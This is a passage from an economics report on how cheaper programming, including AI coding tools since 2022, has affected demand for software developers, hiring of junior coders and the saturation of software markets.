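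If software makes up half the joint cost of software and machines (s = 0.5) and the elasticity of demand with respect to that cost is 1 (η = 1), the price elasticity of software is only 0.5. If machines also get 15 percent cheaper each year, they add about 7.5 points to the annual growth of software output. With productivity growing 3.9 percent a year, output then grows about 9.5 percent a year, almost exactly the growth Bessen recorded, and cheaper machines account for most of it. The effect weakens as machines become a smaller part of the cost. When software is 90 percent of the cost, the same fall in machine prices adds 1.5 points, so output grows about 5 percent a year and employment about 1 percent, even though η is still 1.

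The link also runs the other way. If cheap apps sell more phones, some of what looks like a demand shift is a delayed response to price. In the 6-point case above, the elasticity is 0.85. If one of those six points came from people buying devices because software was cheaper, the full response to price would be 4.3 ÷ 3.9, or 1.1, and cheaper programming would have created jobs after all. A study that counts every phone sale as an outside cause would leave out this part of the response.

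Delayed effects may also make the waves hard to separate. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a theoretical paper on growth, models general-purpose technologies that arrive one after another. Each needs complementary investments before it produces gains, so output and productivity grow slowly or even fall at first and rise later. Writing new software is one such investment. If the model is right, companies hire developers years before the resulting output appears in the statistics, and one wave's gains may fall in the early years of the next. The adoption dates in the timeline would therefore be a poor guide to when each wave had its effect.

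### Splitting an occupation's growth by industry

Some economists have found comparisons that hold one cause constant, which can separate the causes where more history of the same kind cannot. Crane and Soto's method separates changes in an occupation from changes in the industries that employ it. An occupation can shrink because its industries shrink, as happened to sewing-machine operators when imports displaced American textiles, or because its industries need fewer such workers, as happened to telephone operators.

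Let s be the share of an occupation's workers who are in a given industry. The occupation's growth then equals

the sum over industries of s × (growth of the occupation in that industry − growth of the industry)
\+ the sum over industries of s × growth of the industry.

The top line, the within-industry part, measures whether industries are using more or fewer of these workers relative to their other staff. The bottom line, the between-industry part, shows how the occupation would have grown if every industry had kept its mix of jobs.

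For example, suppose 60 of 100 developers work for banks and 40 for software contractors.

| Industry | Share of developers | Growth of the industry's workforce | Growth of its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| Software contractors | 40% | 10% | 5% |

The between-industry part is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percent. The within-industry part is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−5), or −5 percent. The number of developers grows 2 percent, but it would have grown 7 percent if employers had kept the same mix of staff.

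The sum is true by definition, but Crane and Soto's reading of it assumes that a change affecting a whole industry, such as higher demand for its product, makes the industry hire more of everyone in proportion. If so, only something specific to the occupation can move the within-industry part away from zero. When they calculate an industry's growth, they leave out the occupation under study so that its own ups and downs do not affect the comparison.

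They checked the method on census data for 1980 to 2012. Employment of bank tellers stayed roughly flat, although cash machines had taken over much of the work. If tellers had remained the same proportion of bank staff, their number would have grown dramatically, so the method correctly shows that something was replacing them. It also shows large negative within-industry changes for bookkeepers and telephone operators, whose routine work was taken over by computers and automatic switching. It attributes most of the fall and later recovery in employment of petroleum engineers to the oil industry, where old fields declined before shale drilling revived production. Paralegals and programmers of computer-controlled machine tools grew much faster in number than employment in their industries.

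These cases are reassuring, but Crane and Soto chose occupations whose histories economists already knew, and they did not formally test the assumption. Bank tellers also show the method's main limit. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the new branches needed tellers. Changes in regulation also encouraged new branches. The method measures the labour saved in each unit of banking, but its between-industry part combines the equation's price response and demand shift, so it cannot show how many teller jobs cash machines created. The offset did not last. Mann reports that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and was 40 percent lower by 2023.

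The method is even less informative for developers, because many of them make their industry's product. Coders are 45 percent of the staff in computer systems design, the industry that employs the most of them. That industry grows when customers order more software, whether the reason is a lower price or a new phone. In the years before ChatGPT, coder employment grew 4.9 percent a year, while private employment as a whole grew about 1.3 percent. If coder employment had kept pace with the industries that employ coders, it would have grown about one percentage point a year faster than it did. So coders were not, overall, becoming a larger share of staff within their industries in those years, but why those industries expanded remains open.

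The within-industry part also includes the effects of every cause specific to an occupation. This matters for the slowdown in coder jobs that the method finds after 2022. Raymond and Dillon estimate that downturns specific to technical occupations, apart from the effects of AI, explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring since then.

### The launch of cloud computing

Amazon's cloud business cut companies' costs at a date economists can identify. Investors and founders did not expect the cut, and it helped some companies much more than others. An online shop could rent its servers, while a company developing a cancer drug gained little.

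Ewens and colleagues used this difference to study 8,961 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010. They sorted industries by how often company descriptions contained words such as "online", "hosting" or "web". Eight groups, including software, retail and media, counted as exposed to the cloud, and the rest, including semiconductors and biotechnology, served as the comparison. They then subtracted the comparison group's change after 2005 from the exposed group's, which cancels out anything that affected all start-ups equally, such as a general rise in the supply of venture capital.

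First funding rounds in the exposed industries shrank by about 20 percent relative to the others. The number of companies that received a first round each year rose from about 375 to over 700 there and from 350 to about 450 in the other industries. The exposed industries therefore had roughly 45 percent more such companies than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. Investors put smaller sums into more companies, took fewer board seats and abandoned more companies after one round, a strategy known as "spray and pray". The additional companies seem to have been long shots. They had younger and less experienced founders and failed more often, but those that raised a second round had gained 15 to 20 percent more in value since the first.

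Three years after their first round, start-ups in the two groups had raised similar totals. The cloud had therefore made it cheaper to try an idea, but running a large company cost about as much as before.

The evidence that the cloud caused these changes is fairly good. Rounds in the exposed industries were not already shrinking before the launch, and the effect vanished when Ewens and colleagues tested false launch dates a year earlier or later. Leaving out companies connected with smartphones, or the crisis year of 2009, made little difference. Interest in open-source software, measured by Google searches, was steady over the period. Their main checks do not cover the spread of home broadband, which also favoured web companies. Broadband spread gradually, so it cannot easily explain a sudden fall in the size of first rounds in 2006, but it may explain part of the rise in their number.

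If the 20 percent fall in first rounds is treated as a fall in the price of trying an idea, the 45 percent rise in attempts implies an elasticity of about 1.7. Amazon made servers cheaper but left the developer's work much as it was, so this figure reflects how strongly software start-ups respond to a cheaper complement to programming, which is one component of the demand shift. The study doesn't measure how demand for programming responds when programming itself becomes cheaper.

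It does not measure jobs either. The exposed industries gained about 220 more start-ups a year than they would have had otherwise. If each hired ten developers, that would be 2,200 jobs a year, compared with the more than a million Americans who already wrote software. Any large effect would have to come from the few start-ups that became big employers, and some of their developers would have found work elsewhere anyway.

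### Broadband that arrived at different times

Broadband reached British firms at different dates, which allows a similar comparison across places. Early broadband ran over existing telephone lines, so a firm could get it only after engineers had upgraded the local exchange, and the signal weakened with distance from the exchange. Telephone companies had laid out most of the network long before broadband existed, so a firm's distance from its exchange should have little to do with its prospects. DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis (2018), in *Broadband infrastructure, ICT use and firm performance*, used upgrade dates and cable distances to predict which firms would use more information technology. Firms that used more because they had earlier or better access grew in sales or employment but did not become more productive.

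The same economists repeated the exercise with faster fibre lines, which make it practical to rent computers through the cloud. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2025) found that young firms that adopted cloud services gained revenue, employees and productivity. Older firms did not grow, and some closed sites. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reported in 2019 from an early draft of the paper that young adopters had 13 percent more annual employment growth than similar firms without the necessary broadband.

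Both studies credibly estimate how better technology affected the firms that bought it. They count all employees rather than developers specifically, and some of the growth probably came from taking business from competitors. The studies help explain why customers wanted more software, but they don't estimate how much more customers would have bought at a lower price.

The method would be hard to extend to developers, because if a town gets broadband early and its shops order websites, the developers who build them may live somewhere else. Similarly, a country where smartphones spread early would buy more apps, but American or Indian developers might write them. Apple also opened its App Store in dozens of countries at once, which leaves few latecomers to compare, and those probably differed from the early countries in other ways.

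Exchange rates look more promising, because a fall in a country's currency makes its developers cheaper for foreign customers without a new device arriving at the same time. But most of the extra orders might be work that customers would otherwise have sent to another country. The comparison would then measure how readily buyers switch suppliers, and would be little help in judging whether cheaper programming leads them to buy more software overall.

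### Changing the price of programming alone

A better design would compare firms where programming became cheaper with firms where it didn't, while both faced the same phones, networks and interest rates. Raymond and Dillon came close by studying GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant sold to companies since January 2023. Large firms review their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed, and adding a product during a review takes much less effort than starting a separate purchase. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Comparing firms by review date avoids bias, because the firms that chose to adopt early had already been hiring more than the others.

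This comparison cancels out the demand shift and leaves the effect of the tool itself, (ε − 1) × a. Finding the elasticity, ε, then requires a separate measure of how much more each developer produced. If output per developer rose 10 percent and developer employment fell 3 percent, the elasticity would be about 0.7. This short-run figure for individual firms would leave out uses that take years to appear, and it might include customers won from competitors, which add no jobs to the economy as a whole. It would also describe the 2020s, and customers may have responded quite differently in 1985 or 2010.

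None of these studies estimates the price elasticity of demand for developers in the PC, internet or smartphone era, and economists who would need such a figure do not cite one. Crane and Soto write that it is not clear in advance whether demand for coding is elastic, and cite one paper on industrial robots and another on automation and job polarization.

Forecasters have had to assume an elasticity of demand. In 2023 Mann chose 0.25 for developers "in the absence of good empirical data", within a range of 0.15 to 0.7 for labour in general. Mann still expected computer jobs to grow 5.5 percent by 2025. The existing trend added 4 points to the forecast and new AI industries added 3.5, while existing firms buying more programming at the lower cost added only 1 and job losses subtracted 3. If an elasticity of 0.25 had applied throughout the period Bessen studied, cheaper programming would explain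 only about 1 of the 9.3 points of yearly output growth. The other 8.3 points would have had to come from growth in demand at unchanged prices.

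## What AI coding tools have done to hiring since 2022

In earlier eras, cheaper programming usually arrived together with cheaper machines or new devices. Since late 2022, developers have had AI tools that write code from a description, and no new device has spread as the smartphone did, so this period is the closest to a test of cheaper programming alone. It is still a poor test, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and just as technology companies were starting to regret hiring so many people during the pandemic.

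### How much more developers produce

The first trials studied coding assistants, which suggest the next few lines as a developer types. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a small web server and found that GitHub Copilot raised their productivity by 56 percent. Cui and colleagues then ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers, and those with an assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most.

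METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one, and the tasks where AI was allowed took 19 percent longer. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even slows people down, on large established programs, though it notes that none of the studies it reviewed was designed to test this.

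METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for developers who had taken part before and 4 percent for new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect. METR believes the true gains were larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

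By 2026 many companies had moved on to agents, which carry out whole tasks by editing files and running tests. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April of that year. Engineers who took up agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to the code) than they otherwise would have. They already had the Copilot assistant in their editors, so this is the additional gain from using agents. The estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial because the engineers chose whether to adopt agents.

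More code did not always mean more finished software. Chen and Stratton found that 718 firms produced 23 percent more pull requests with agents, but they found no clear increase in completed work items and could rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. CircleCI, a company whose service builds and tests code, saw a similar pattern, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. Overall activity on the service rose 59 percent, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version that leads to releases, fell 7 percent.

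Developers' own estimates are higher. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and the typical answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. METR asked about value because speed can mislead. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked many times faster, but the dashboard may be worth little if nobody would have spent a week on it. METR's earlier trial showed that developers judge their own gains badly.

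Leaving the self-reports aside, these studies suggest that tools in use up to early 2026 raised finished output per developer by between nothing and about 30 percent. The upper figure is Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software releases. Agents available in late 2026 do far more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot shows how quickly the tools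 are improving but not how much they help in total.

### Coder employment after ChatGPT

Crane and Soto compared coder employment growth before and after November 2022, using household survey data that run to about the start of 2026. The table's last column removes industry trends using the method described in the previous section.

| Where coders work | Growth per year before ChatGPT | Growth per year after | Change in growth with industry trends removed |
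|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | −3.2 points |
| Industries where over 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | −3.6 points |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | −3.0 points |

Coder employment therefore kept growing after ChatGPT, but much more slowly. Crane and Soto convert the slowdown into jobs by starting from 5.735 million coders in November 2022 and taking off 3 percent a year for three years:

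5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000.

That is how many more coder jobs might have existed without AI. Most of the people who would have filled them probably found other work, so it is not a count of unemployed coders. The 3.2-point estimate has a statistical range of about 2 to 4.5 points a year, which would put the figure between about 340,000 and 740,000 jobs.

Most versions of a check on the occupations least exposed to AI show no comparable slowdown, which supports the result. Coders' wages also show no break in 2022, which suggests that employers adjusted the number of coders rather than their pay.

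The estimate depends partly on who counts as a coder. Software developers and computer programmers make up only about 45 percent of the group. Another third belong to a category that combines computer scientists with web developers, and the rest include database administrators, mathematicians and some physicists. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Leaving out software developers made little difference. The slowdown is therefore not limited to developers, and the 500,000 figure is not a count of missing developer jobs.

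The timing is also hard to interpret. A statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It found others in March 2020, when the pandemic began, and in October 2017, for no obvious reason. Crane and Soto suspect that the test treated the end of the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT as a single change. They also note that the gap between actual and expected coder employment widened significantly only in the middle of 2024. That fits the spread of AI tools better than the rise in interest rates two years earlier, although companies can take years to cut back after a boom.

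### Interest rates, over-hiring and a tax change

Higher interest rates are the most obvious rival explanation. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, the month the Federal Reserve started raising rates and ten months before companies could buy Copilot. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job ads fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that decline also began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

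Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Crane and Soto used payroll records, which cover far more workers than the household survey, to compare growth in the industries that employ the most coders.

| Employment growth per year | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Industries where over 10% of staff are coders | 3.8% | 4.7% | −1.0% |
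| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Most other industries that grew fast before the pandemic have also grown fast since, though a little less so. Crane and Soto found that by mid-2025 the coder-intensive industries had grown exactly as much as this pattern would predict. The stall in these industries after 2022 had cancelled out their extra growth during the boom, so it can be explained without AI.

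Over-hiring across whole industries cannot explain why coders fell behind their colleagues in the same industries. Over-hiring of coders in particular could, but that is less likely because coder employment in late 2022 had only just returned to its pre-pandemic path.

A change in tax law might have affected developers specifically. Until 2022, American companies could deduct the cost of research and development, including developers' pay, from that year's income. From 2022, a law passed in 2017 made them spread the deduction over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have owed no tax under the old rule. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the deduction started halfway through the year, so it would have owed 21 percent of the remaining $900,000, or $189,000, despite making no profit.

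Crane and Soto cite one study that found the tax change reduced research spending and another, with a broader sample, that found no fall in companies' own research. They see some evidence against the tax explanation in the similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the change should matter less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, so if the tax rule had been a main cause, hiring should have picked up afterwards.

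### Copilot and hiring at 5,414 firms

Comparing firms with each other at the same time avoids much of this difficulty, because they all face the same interest rates and tax law. But simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not would still mislead, because the buyers hired unusually heavily in 2021. That hiring explains most of two conflicting results in Raymond and Dillon's data. After late 2022, the buyers' hiring fell 10 percent relative to the others, which suggests that AI destroyed jobs, but their technical headcount rose 7 percent, which suggests that it created them.

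Raymond and Dillon compared firms by the date of their scheduled GitHub contract review, which made it easier to adopt AI coding tools. The 5,414 firms employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38 percent of the American programming workforce, and the data run to June 2025. Twelve months after a review, firms hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month than firms still awaiting review. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a fall of about 14 percent.

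That figure averages over all reviewed firms, but the review raised the share that had adopted Copilot by only 19.3 percentage points. If the whole fall in hiring came from the firms that adopted because of the review, their own fall must have been much larger. On the logarithmic scale that the study uses,

−0.079 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.41,

which is a fall of about 34 percent in monthly hiring. Raymond and Dillon prefer a quarterly version, which gives 29 percent. At a firm that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter, it would mean 39. This larger estimate is much less certain, since its margin of error runs from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent.

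The firms did not lay people off. Neither departures nor total technical headcount changed measurably, as one would expect from a modest fall in hiring at a large employer. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent cut in hiring meant 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 percent of its technical staff. Firms also advertised 14 percent fewer technical jobs, but the advertisements stayed open for as long as before, so firms wanted fewer people and were not having more trouble finding them.

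Nearly all of the fall was in junior jobs that consist largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon measured the share of each job's described duties that involved writing, testing or explaining code. It ranged from 47 percent for software engineers to 5 percent for design engineers.

| Technical hires at firms that adopted because of a review | Estimated change after a year |
|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% |
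| Junior software engineers | −40% |
| Experienced software engineers | No detectable change |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | No detectable change |

Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical recruits went into coding-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adopting it cut this share to 52 percent. Firms hired about as many experienced software engineers as before, but the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to have a graduate degree.

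Raymond and Dillon also checked whether work had shifted to India, since AI could help distant teams understand unfamiliar programs. They found no such shift. Hiring in India may have slowed more than at home, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. AI may compete most directly with offshore teams if they do more of the work that a client can specify in advance.

Two checks support the main result. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring, and reviews after the launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which would have fallen in a general hiring freeze. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but Microsoft would not obviously want to advertise a fall in hiring.

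Quarterly technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024. Copilot would account for 10 percent of that fall if the small average effect of a review applied to every firm, and 51 percent if every firm that bought Copilot responded as strongly as those that adopted it because of a review. An intermediate assumption gives 19 percent. The rest must have other causes, which could include interest rates, over-hiring, the tax change and other uses of AI.

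During these years, Copilot mostly completed lines and answered questions about code. Anthropic and Cursor began selling their coding agents to large companies only after the data end, so the results do not show what happens when a tool can do a junior developer's whole task.

### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reached a similar conclusion about beginners using records from the payroll company ADP. Brookings reports that they found employment fell more for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while exposure made little difference for older workers. According to Crane and Soto, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell about 12 percent relative to the least exposed. If the whole gap were lost jobs, it would amount to about 475,000, but that figure covers every exposed occupation, not only software, and part of the gap could be due to other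 young workers doing better.

However, Eckhardt and Goldschlag, also cited by Brookings, found that unemployment had risen less for workers in occupations exposed to AI than for others. Their household survey is too small to separate narrow age groups in much detail, so it could miss a fall in employment that affected only beginners. Brookings considers the evidence inconclusive, partly because researchers' measures of exposure conflict and because exposed occupations also differ from the rest in ways such as how much they over-hired.

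In the payroll study, as in other comparisons between occupations, a slump confined to technology could look like an effect of AI, because employers often cut junior hiring first in a downturn. Raymond and Dillon's evidence is stronger on this point because, among firms in the same slump, those with earlier reviews cut junior coding jobs more than those with later reviews.

These results are surprising because less experienced developers gained the most from AI in early trials. But a tool that makes beginners much faster can still reduce demand for them if experienced developers can use it to do beginners' work. The results also fit Imas and Shukla's argument that firms gain most by automating jobs with few tasks.

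### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements make AI's effect on jobs look larger than the hiring data do. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several of them and concluded that AI was rarely the reason for the cuts. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap, which makes Snapchat, cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. Some of those cuts affected many kinds of staff in its augmented-reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI would be expected to fall mainly on programming and similar jobs across the company. When the software company Intuit cut about 3,000 jobs in May, its chief executive denied press reports that AI was the cause.

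Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 59 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. Official filings are consistent with this. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

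This is good evidence that working AI systems had not caused mass layoffs by early 2026, but weaker evidence that AI had not reduced employment. Companies have little reason to tick the box, and the notices cover layoffs, while Raymond and Dillon found the effect in hiring.

Expectations about AI have also affected jobs. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap as a sign that executives believe exaggerated stories. The cuts made in anticipation still removed jobs, and Crane and Soto point out that a company expecting AI to replace workers may stop hiring before its productivity has risen. If the expectations prove wrong, those companies will have to hire again.

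### Record employment alongside weak hiring

The number of software developers can reach a record while new developers struggle to find work, because employment depends on departures as well as hiring. Monthly hiring at the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study that never bought Copilot fell from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. A company with 1,000 developers that made the same cut would hire 18 a month instead of 27, but it would still grow if fewer than 18 left each month because other companies were also hiring less.

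| | Hired per month | Left per month | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hiring | 27 | 22 | 60 |
| Weak hiring | 18 | 17 | 12 |

The company's hiring has fallen by a third, which a graduate looking for a first job would notice, but it still employs a record number of developers at the end of every month. Any growth from a peak sets a new record, so Bessen's count of 2.5 million developers in February 2026 is consistent with the slowdown Crane and Soto describe.

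Job advertisements for software developers on Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, which undid most or all of their pandemic rise. Crane and Soto reported in March 2026 that advertisements had been mostly flat since 2024 and had recently edged up. This fall exaggerates the loss of demand, because companies also advertise to replace people who leave. When fewer people change jobs, advertisements drop even if the number of jobs does not.

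Job advertisements recovered slightly as coding agents spread, which is evidence against the view that agents quickly ended the demand for developers. This evidence is not conclusive, because lower interest rates and the restored tax deduction would also have helped. The studies also do not cover the strongest tools, because Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, Crane and Soto's around the start of 2026 and Chen and Stratton's in March 2026.

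### From single firms to the whole market

Suppose a contractor with 100 developers adopts an AI tool, lowers its prices, wins customers from its competitors and grows to 110 developers. If the competitors together lose 25, a study comparing the contractor with them will find that AI created jobs, even though the market as a whole has lost 15. The error can also go the other way. If large companies stop hiring juniors, some of those juniors may join smaller companies that could not compete for them before, or start-ups that can now afford to build a product. The large companies' figures would then show a loss that did not occur across the market. Raymond and Dillon raise both possibilities and do not claim to measure total employment.

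Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't also misses how the whole market responds to lower prices. If AI makes software cheaper everywhere and hospitals order more from every supplier, both groups gain and the difference between them does not change.

The results are also too imprecise to determine the elasticity, even for the adopting firms. Raymond and Dillon estimate that headcount fell 1.6 percent at reviewed firms, which implies a fall of about 8 percent at the firms that adopted because of a review, with a margin of error from about −23 to +10 percent. If each developer there became 26 percent more productive, as in the field experiments, the formula from the previous section gives an elasticity between 0.6 and 0.7, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 1.4. Demand could therefore be either inelastic or elastic.

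Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents, but their estimates are also consistent with a fall in engineering staff of up to 13.8 percent. Raymond and Dillon studied large companies that were 47 years old on average, and they suggest that smaller and younger firms may respond to cheaper software by expanding faster and hiring more.

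## Whether software markets are saturated, and the data that would settle it

Saturation ended job growth in cloth, steel and cars, when buyers as a whole no longer wanted much more of them. The studies of AI and hiring cannot show whether software has reached that point, because they compare one firm with another. Bessen accepts that software could become saturated, but says demand has responded strongly and steadily to lower prices for decades, and finds it hard to see why another 50 percent gain in productivity would end that. Much of that growth in demand may have come from new devices and networks rather than lower prices, so it is weak support for the prediction. Consumers, companies and public bodies also buy software for different reasons, and one of these markets can become saturated while another keeps growing.

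### Why demand might be running out

Most people who want a calendar, a photo editor or a word processor already have one, and most large companies already have payroll and accounting systems. *The Vibe Coding Effect* (Tilley, 2026) reports, using data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. Developers had better tools and more free code in 2024 than in 2016, so higher costs do not explain the fall. Mobile games, one of the oldest kinds of app, earned 4.5 percent less in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 9to5Mac's *Non-gaming apps drove mobile spending growth in Q2 as games fell 4.5%* (2026).

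Old categories can still grow, though. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted installations through Homebrew, a tool that some Mac users, many of them developers, use to install programs. Yearly installations of Notion, a program for notes and planning, rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, decades after the first such programs went on sale. New categories also keep appearing. In the first quarter of 2026, phone revenue grew 235 percent for the AI assistant Claude and 119 percent for Gemini, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Global IAP revenue hits $43.5B in Q1 2026* (2026). This growth is a demand shift, because people were buying something that had not existed a few years earlier, so it does not show that cheaper calendars or payroll programs would sell better.

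Consumer software also competes for people's time. In 2025 smartphone users spent an average of 3.6 hours a day in apps and opened 34 different apps a month, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Mobile app spending climbs to $167bn as monetization outpaces growth in 2025*. Total hours rose 3.8 percent and downloads rose 0.8 percent, so much of the time people spend in a new app comes from other apps. Spending is less limited than time. In-app purchases grew 10.6 percent to $167 billion. That is about 3 cents per hour of use, roughly 6.5 percent more than the year before. In the United States, however, growth in spending slowed to 3.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

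The limit on hours matters much less for business software. A program that matches invoices to orders overnight runs without anyone's attention and may save a clerk several hours a week.

Later features tend to be worth less than early ones. Malo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that pays for a professional image editor but needs only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. It would gain almost nothing from another hundred functions. A function that fits one customer's way of working may be worth a lot to that customer, but vendors seldom write it because nobody else would buy it. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for developers, 13,338 respondents said what kinds of software they built in-house. Sixty-three percent made internal tools for their teams, and only 18.6 percent said they were replacing a paid vendor, so much of this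 work probably met needs that no vendor was serving. The respondents were developers who chose to answer, so the survey cannot show how common such needs are elsewhere.

Something other than software often holds a customer back. A better scheduling program cannot give a hospital more surgeons, and a small manufacturer may have nobody to decide what a new system should do. The technology research firm Gartner expected in its *Forecast Analysis* (2024) that small and midsize businesses would drive growth in software spending, but that companies with 250 to 999 employees would struggle to find qualified staff.

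People who believe in unmet demand point to how bad much software still is. Dentists and schools have poor websites, clerks retype invoices from emails into accounting programs, and some public agencies depend on 40-year-old systems. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL because the state's old computers could not keep up with unemployment claims. But these needs add to demand only if customers would pay to meet them. For years a dentist has been able to put up a decent website for around $20 a month, so price is probably not what stops those who still have poor ones. Replacing a benefits system means moving decades of records while payments continue, and cheaper code reduces only part of that cost.

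A British scheme offers some evidence on whether small firms would buy more software if it were cheaper. From January 2022 the government paid half the price, up to £5,000, of approved software for accounting, online sales and customer records. Ministers closed the scheme early, in February 2023, because few firms had applied. The short list of approved products may explain part of the low demand, but the discount was not enough to persuade most of these firms to buy.

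### More apps and code, but little more use

The first widely used coding agents appeared in February 2025, and developers have since released far more software. The table compares growth in output with growth in use. The GitHub figures come from Malo and colleagues. The App Store figures are Sensor Tower estimates in The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), and the worldwide figures are the 2025 figures given above.

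| Measure | Kind | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Code uploads to GitHub, first quarter of 2026 | Output | 80% |
| New public projects on GitHub, latest twelve months | Output | 67% |
| New apps in the App Store, first half of 2026 | Output | About 100% |
| App Store downloads, first half of 2026 | Use | 2% |
| App downloads worldwide, 2025 | Use | 0.8% |
| Hours spent in apps worldwide, 2025 | Use | 3.8% |
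| In-app purchases worldwide, 2025 | Revenue | 10.6% |

Developers released about 600,000 new iPhone and iPad apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 2026 will pass the record of about 890,000, set in 2016. Growth in new free code packages also rose, from 1 percent a year before the agents to 23 percent after them on the main Python registry, and from 19 to 123 percent on the Rust registry. Malo and colleagues caution that spam and changes in registry policy may account for some of this, and that the timing alone cannot show that agents caused the growth.

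More apps do not necessarily mean more work for developers. The Star describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who used AI tools to make a news app in seven weeks and then a scrapbooking app in about one. A developer who speeds up that much has to make seven times as many apps to stay equally busy, although some of the speedup must have come from his experience making the first app. The news app made about $500 in profit, a small fraction of a developer's pay for seven weeks. The scrapbooking app made about $3,000, roughly a developer's pay for one week.

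Demirer and colleagues tracked the release and use of new apps in four marketplaces. Between 2023 and early 2025, Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month, and by April 2026 it was gaining about 100,000. Releases on Google Play fell for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. Only SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no increase. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

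Most of the extra apps found almost no users. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. If monthly releases rose from 40,000 to 60,000 over the year, the number of new apps reaching ten ratings would have stayed at about 8,400 a month, and the whole increase would have consisted of apps with hardly any audience.

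Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not match users' tastes better, because well-matched apps would have reached even a low threshold of use. This is more convincing for Chrome, where the threshold was ten downloads, than for Apple, where it was based on ratings. Few people rate apps, so an app written for the members of a sports club might have a hundred satisfied users and no ratings.

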